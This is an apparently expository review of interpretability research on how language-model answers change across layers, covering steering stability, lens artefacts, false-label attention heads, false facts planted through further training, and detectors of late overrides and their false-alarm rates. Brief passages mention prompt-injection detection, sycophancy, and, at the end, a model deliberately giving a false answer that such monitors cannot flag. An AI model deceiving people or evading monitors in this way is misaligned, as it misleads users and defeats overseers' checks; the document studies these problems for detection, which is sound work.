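Training constrains some parts of a Jacobian more than others. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) proved in *How to track your tangent space* that, under mild conditions, a model's response to changes outside its normal range of activations can be altered without affecting its ordinary outputs. Two models with the same ordinary outputs could therefore need different gains, and the effect of a steering vector that pushes activations outside that range may depend on these unconstrained responses.

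### What the stability guarantees cover

For the linearised network with feedback, Skifstad and colleagues bound the deviation at layer l by

‖δ(l)‖ ≤ ‖Φ(l,1)‖ · ‖δ(1)‖ + Σ ‖Φ(l,i+1)‖ · (‖ε(i)‖ + ½ c(i) · ‖δ(i)‖²)

Φ(l,i) is the combined effect of the controlled layers from i to l−1, ε(i) is the error in the reference path, and c(i) is an upper bound on the curvature that linearisation ignores. The sum runs over the layers before l. If every controlled layer halves deviations and adds an error of at most 0.1, the deviation eventually stays below about 0.2.

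The bound held in ten test runs on Gemma 2 2B, with c(i) estimated as the largest value in a sample of runs. These results support the approximation but don't cover the worst case. The proof also assumes a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the reference path, but the method used measures only the error along v.

Even perfect tracking would only keep v · h(l) at its target. If v represents honesty poorly, the controller will hold the wrong quantity steady, and it may change other features. The plan also covers only a single pass through the layers, but each generated token becomes part of the next input, which can change the text in ways the plan does not account for.

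Steering needs separate tests on long texts because damage could build up over many edits. *VERS* (2026) added a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer to reduce expressions of doubt. The edited states stayed in the attention cache, where later tokens could attend to them. Steering removed at least 99% of detected doubt up to the 50th paragraph, and the effect did not fade. Random vectors of the same length did not have this effect. With steering, repetition fell over the course of the answer.

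Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, apply feedback along the text instead of through the layers. Their controller steers more often when recent tokens have fallen behind a target alignment s with the chosen direction. Its stability proof assumes that

s(t+1) = φ · s(t) + (1 − φ) · b + g · m(t) + noise

where φ is how much alignment carries over to the next token, b is its unsteered level, g is the effect of steering, and m(t) is 1 if the controller steers token t and 0 otherwise. Eshraghi and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to this linear approximation and not to the full process of generating text.

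## Detecting late changes to a model's answer

A model can change its answer without any steering, when the middle layers favour "Rome" and the last few layers replace it with "Paris". If the middle layers were right, someone monitoring the residual stream could catch the mistake before the user saw it. But three other events can look like this kind of override in a plot of the answer margin. The table gives invented margins of "Rome" over "Paris" in a 32-layer model:

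| Event | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correction | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Change in confidence | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Lens artefact, read with the logit lens | −3 | −3 | −2 | 3 |
| The same run, read with the tuned lens | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Override | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | −2 |

In the ordinary correction, "Paris" has a slight lead before the model has done much with the prompt. In the second row, the probability of "Rome" falls from 99% to 73%, but "Rome" remains the answer. In the third event, the two lenses give different results for the same run, and the sharp switch in the logit lens's readout may only mean that the last layers moved the answer into output coordinates. In the override, "Rome" leads by 3 for many layers before another answer overtakes it.

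Telling the first event from the last requires a definition of "settled". For example, an answer could count as settled once its margin has stayed above 2 for five layers in a row.

### How often models revise an early guess

The rule has to be strict because revisions are common. Gupta and colleagues gave four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters unfinished passages from Wikipedia and read the top token after every layer with the tuned lens. Roughly 60–80% of the top tokens from early layers differed from the final prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the first layer's top tokens were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of the final predictions. A rare token that ranked first after layer 1 was almost never the final prediction.

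Some of these early guesses may come from the lens. The logit lens shows mostly rare tokens in the same layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure to decode early states. But a tuned lens that could extract nothing from the vector would also predict common words, because that minimises its training loss. They report that each token's average probability under the tuned lens matches its average in the model's output, but a lens that ignored the vector could produce the same match. Their second check is more convincing. They retrained the lens with the weight of the token "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still very often the top prediction in early layers.

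Late switches between plausible answers are also normal. On multiple-choice MMLU questions, Pythia 6.9B moved the four option letters into the top ranks by about the middle of the network, but the leading option kept changing after that. On a sentiment task, "positive" was ahead on average until the last layer.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed these two phases without a lens. They copied the activation at the answer position from a sentiment question into an MMLU question, at the same layer. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but at a late layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens placed this transition at about the right depth in three models but too late in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an option, stayed near the top.

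The layer at which a change counts as late also depends on the token. In Pythia 6.9B, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. For facts with three-token answers, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. A change at layer 22 would therefore be unusually late for a determiner but normal for the first token of a name.

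### Late attention that copies false labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) documented an early case of late layers making answers worse. They gave eleven models classification tasks preceded by worked examples, which in some prompts were systematically mislabelled, for instance by calling every positive review negative. When they used the logit lens to read answers from intermediate layers, accuracy in the early layers was similar for correct and false labels, then diverged at what they call a critical layer. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this was between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets.

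To find the cause, they removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16 and averaged the accuracy over 14 datasets:

| Removed after layer 16 | Accuracy with false labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Everything | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Late attention thus accounts for nearly all of the late damage in GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX, however, removing it didn't help.

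Halawi and colleagues then used a toy task, with items such as "beet" labelled "sport", to look for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples in the same class. The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. Removing these five heads, about 1% of the model's total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between false and correct labels across the 14 datasets, while removing five random heads had little effect.

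This is good causal evidence, but it concerns averages. A fall in accuracy from 48% to 37% means that at least 11 in 100 answers went from right to wrong, but it doesn't show that those answers had a large margin beforehand. The accuracy measure also corrects for each model's bias towards certain labels, so it isn't the same as the share of correct outputs. Stopping at the critical layer improved performance on most datasets even when the labels were correct, so a late loss of accuracy isn't by itself evidence of false information in the prompt.

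Belrose and colleagues later extended the method to detect prompt injection, in which someone inserts text into a prompt to take over the model's behaviour.

### A false fact added by further training

False information can also enter through training. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 well-known facts and varied the share of texts that stated a false version. The models gave the false answer 27–33% of the time when half the texts were false, and more than 55% of the time when at least 90% were false.

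They used the logit lens to track how far the correct answer led the false one through the layers of the 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter model. The clearest override concerned the fastest land animal. After the model had been trained on false texts, "cheetah" still led "tiger" by 2 or 3 at layer 24, about 70% of the way through the network. The two were level at around layer 28, and by the end "tiger" led by about 11.5.

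That pattern isn't typical of the 52 facts. For the question about a striped relative of the horse, the false answer "okapi" was already ahead of "zebra" at layer 9. With only false texts, the average margin was close to zero in the middle layers, with a standard deviation of up to about 6, and fell to −7.3 at the last layer. So the wrong answer usually gained most of its lead late, but the right answer often had no clear lead before then.

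The early readings are unreliable too. "Cheetah" led by about 18 before the first layer. At that point the vector at the last position depends only on the prompt's last token, so it can't contain information about the rest of the question. This lead must be an artefact of the lens, and some of it may persist into the next few layers.

Churina and colleagues also replaced the poisoned model's activation at the last prompt position with one from the clean model. This restored up to 56.8% of the correct answers and worked best in late layers. Patches near the output replace more of what determines the answer, so we would expect late patches to work better regardless of where the damage began. Ablating single attention heads gives more specific evidence. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the heads with the largest effects on the margin were concentrated in the late layers.

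### Text that overrides an image

When an image and its accompanying text conflict, a vision-language model sometimes answers from the text. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, gave LLaVA-1.6 an image of a yellow banana with a caption describing it as brown. "Yellow" was the top token at around layers 19 to 21, but "brown" then overtook it and became the answer.

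They built a set of 5,969 questions in which the image supports one answer and the text another. To study overrides, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when the text agreed with the image, so that its errors on the conflicting versions weren't simply due to misreading the image. They then located the main change in three steps.

First, they computed the entropy of the prediction at each layer,

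H(l) = −Σ P(i) log P(i)

which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The onset is the layer with the largest drop in entropy from the layer before. If the entropies are 9, 8.8, 5 and 4.6, it is the third layer. In the models they tested, the onset came at 25–40% of the depth. Starting there excludes most of the unstable early guesses.

Second, they compared the predictions P and Q of each pair of neighbouring layers after the onset, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

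JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The transition layer is the layer where this divergence peaks. Third, they subtracted the average margin before the transition from the average margin after it. The margin is the log probability of the image's answer minus that of the text's answer.

The peak can't distinguish an override from a correction because the divergence is symmetric. A change from 80% "yellow" and 20% "brown" to 30% "yellow" and 70% "brown" has a divergence of 0.13, and so does the reverse change. In LLaVA-1.6, the peaks occurred at similar depths whether the model was right or wrong. The direction of change separated the groups much better. The margin moved towards the text in 85% of failures, and towards the image in 89% of the cases where the model resisted the misleading text.

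Some of this separation follows from the definitions. In a failure, the text's answer wins, so the margin has to end below zero. If every margin started near zero, the direction would always match the outcome. The earlier layers are more informative. The average margin in failures was positive through the early and middle layers, so the image's answer was ahead on average before it lost.

In practice, a monitor doesn't know which answer the image supports. Li and colleagues therefore take the top token at the transition layer and combine its probability there, D, with its retention ρ, the share of that probability left at the output (at most 1):

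λ = D · (1 − ρ)

If "yellow" has a probability of 0.8 at the transition layer and 0.1 at the final layer, ρ is 0.125 and λ is 0.7. The method then mixes the two layers' logits, weighting the transition layer by λ and the final layer by 1 − λ. Accuracy on the conflict questions rose from 42.4% to 49.5% in LLaVA-1.6, and from 75.6% to 77.4% in the stronger Qwen3-VL.

The score λ measures only whether a confident answer disappeared. A confident mistake that later layers corrected would score just as high, and the method would partly restore the mistake. The higher accuracy means the method helped more often than it hurt on these questions. Li and colleagues did no patching, so their results don't identify the layers or heads that caused the switch.

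### Errors that form early

Some wrong answers do not replace an earlier right one. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-Omni, a model that can answer questions about sound. They collected 73 clips for which it answered correctly from the audio but wrongly from its own written caption. For example, it answered "lion" from the audio of a roar but "wolf" from the caption.

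In the caption runs, the logit lens showed the wrong concept first taking over at a median of 12% of the model's depth, and before the output layer in 84.9% of cases. In a separate test with real audio, evidence of the correct answer also first became readable at about 12% of the depth. These errors therefore formed about as early as correct answers do, and the model usually didn't revise them.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that early logit-lens readings are noisy, so the 12% is approximate. Patching supports the broader conclusion that the last layers are too late to supply missing audio information. In ten cases where removing the sound had made the model fail, restoring the audio activations in roughly the first third of the network fixed all ten answers, while restoring them in the last fifth fixed none.

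These results are compatible with those for images and text. In the image experiments, the model had the right information and lost it, whereas the captions left out the decisive detail, so the model had nothing to override. An error rate alone doesn't show how many errors are of each kind.

### The best layer for detection may not be the best for correction

In *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tried to detect and correct errors while Llama 3 8B solved competition maths problems. Their detector compares the same layer at successive tokens rather than successive layers at one token. It triggers when the residual stream nearly reverses direction between two tokens (a cosine below −0.6) and the prediction read from that layer is uncertain. The system then discards the latest token, adds a steering vector and generates the token again.

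Detection was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong solution is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Layer | AUC for detection | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.718 | 29.2% |
| 16 | 0.652 | 44.0% |

Without correction, accuracy was 28.8%, so layer 14 was better for detecting errors but nearly useless for correcting them. However, Gupta and Kumar calculated the steering vectors from activations at layer 16, which gave that layer an advantage. A fair comparison would require new vectors for layer 14. One could also detect errors at layer 14 and correct them at layer 16.

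### Detectors that read the path through the layers

A detector can also use the whole sequence of updates. This should make it less dependent on wording and topic, because subtracting one layer's state from the next cancels content that stays the same. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that the subtraction also discards useful information about where each update started. Its detector therefore combines the updates with limited information about the state, namely which of 128 learned regions it falls in and its direction at six layers.

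The detectors had to pick the correct answer from several candidates, using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it read each one. They trained on a single benchmark. This table gives their accuracy on that benchmark and their average on seven others:

| Training benchmark | Detector | Same benchmark | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | Linear probe on one layer | 69.0% | 64.1% |
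| | Updates only | 62.2% | 63.2% |
| | Updates and states | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Linear probe on one layer | 86.4% | 45.6% |
| | Updates only | 90.1% | 58.2% |
| | Updates and states | 93.4% | 66.7% |

The probe trained on HellaSwag lost almost half its accuracy on new tasks, so a good score on the training task is weak evidence that a detector has found a general sign of error. States from the middle third of the network worked better on reasoning tasks than those from the last third (75.6% compared with 69.5%).

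The detector was less useful for small factual errors. On three of four factual test sets, using the model's own probabilities to choose an answer gave the right one more often than using the detector. Choosing among candidates is also easier than monitoring, because it only requires ranking the answers, while monitoring requires a threshold for raising an alarm about a single answer.

### When attention can no longer change the answer

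None of these readings shows when an answer stops depending on later layers. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, define a causal measure of this. They run the model normally up to layer k, then remove the attention outputs from layer k onwards while the MLPs continue to work. D(k) is the difference between the resulting prediction and the normal one, for example the KL divergence. With a tolerance ε, the critical depth is

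k* = the smallest k for which D(k′) ≤ ε at every k′ ≥ k

Suppose the differences for layers 16 to 20 are 0.30, 0.04, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01, those for later layers are smaller still, and the tolerance ε is 0.05. The critical depth is 19. Layer 17 doesn't qualify because the difference exceeds the tolerance again at layer 18.

In the 24-layer Pythia 410M, removing attention from a chosen layer onward generally changed the predictions less when the removal started later, but the pattern varied between tokens in the same prompt. Some decline in the effect is unavoidable because a later start removes fewer updates. Nishikawa and colleagues illustrate the results with two prompts, which are too few to establish a typical critical depth.

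The answer margin is better than KL divergence for detecting overrides, because KL divergence can be tiny when two close answers swap places. If removing attention from layer 21 onwards keeps "Rome" as the answer, late attention helped cause the switch to "Paris". If the answer still changes to "Paris", the late MLPs may be responsible, and a researcher can test them the same way.

One version of the method removes attention outputs at every position, and the other removes them at every position except the last. Comparing the two could show where the override enters. Halawi and colleagues found heads that copy false labels directly to the last position, so the first version should block these heads but the second might not.

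### A test for overrides

A convincing test has to combine these methods, because each of them leaves some of the four events indistinguishable:

1. Choose the candidate answers and the rule for "settled" in advance, then record the margin at every layer with two lenses.
2. Find the runs in which a settled answer loses, and note the layers where the lead changes.
3. Replace the suspected updates with those from a matched run without the suspected influence, or suppress them.
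4. Repeat the measurements on correct answers with similar questions, token types and final margins.
5. Keep all the thresholds fixed and test the detector on tasks that played no part in the earlier steps.

If the logit lens shows a late change in step 1 and the tuned lens shows none, the change may be real or an artefact of the logit lens. A tuned lens learns to predict the final output, so if late layers often override a certain kind of answer, it may show the replacement long before the switch happens. The matched answers in step 4 help distinguish the two cases. If the logit lens shows the same switch on ordinary prompts, the lens is more likely the cause.

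In step 3, suppose the margin of "Rome" is 3 at layer 20 and −2 at the output, and one attention head contributes −4 of the change. In the matched run, the same head contributes 0.5. Replacing the head's original output with its output from the matched run should raise the final margin by 4.5, to 2.5, if nothing else changes in response. Self-repair could make the actual increase smaller, so the final margin matters more than the head's direct contribution.

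The matched run depends on the suspected cause. For false examples, it would use the same examples with correct labels. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, it would leave out the opinion.

### What could cause the switch

The circuit account predicts that the same few components cause the switch across many prompts, and that patching them prevents it. The five heads in GPT-J partly fit this prediction, since they also affected tasks that weren't used to find them. But removing them left more than 60% of the accuracy gap, so either the circuit is larger or the rest of the gap comes from many small contributions, as the path ensemble account predicts.

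Iterative refinement predicts that a settled answer will be reversed only if later layers move the estimate towards a different target. Removing one of those layers would then barely change the result, because the others would still reverse the answer. Suppose the margin is 3, the new target is −3, and each of ten remaining layers closes 20% of the gap. The final margin is −2.36, and skipping one layer changes it only to −2.19.

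### Rare overrides produce many false alarms

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time if overrides are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are overrides, and a detector catches 80% of them and raises false alarms on 10% of the rest:

true flags = 0.8 × 50 = 40

false flags = 0.1 × 950 = 95

Only 40 of the 135 flags (30%) are right. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 4% for half of the flags to be right. On a test set with 500 overrides and 500 other answers, the same detector would produce 400 true flags and 50 false ones, so 89% of its flags would be right. A balanced test set can make a detector look far more useful than it would be in practice.

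Gupta and Kumar's detector shows the same effect with real figures. On 200 maths problems, 78% of its alarms were right, although it caught only 27% of wrong solutions and raised false alarms on 22% of correct ones. These figures imply that the model got about 150 of the 200 problems wrong. If the model had got only 5% wrong, and the detector had caught the same share of wrong solutions and flagged the same share of correct ones, about 6% of its alarms would have been right.

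Automatic correction makes false flags more harmful. In the invented example, suppose all 95 false flags fall on correct answers. If the correction repairs 60% of the flagged overrides and spoils 20% of the flagged correct answers, it fixes 24 answers and breaks 19. Asking the model to check flagged answers, or passing them to a person, would do less damage.

### Answers that no such detector can flag

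A detector of late changes can't flag a wrong answer that was ahead from the start. Such answers include those based on missing information, like the ones from the audio captions, and false facts that become the leading answer in early layers, like "okapi". The model may also be wrong because it never learned the right answer.

The mistake may have happened at an earlier token. If a model writes "4 × 7 = 27" and then repeats 27 as its final answer, 27 could be the top-ranked answer at every layer of the last step. Finding this error requires checking the step that first produced 27.

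A model that deliberately gives a false answer might also favour that answer at every layer. A probe might still find the true answer in the residual stream, but if the true answer is never the leading candidate for the next token, the answer margin will not show a late switch.
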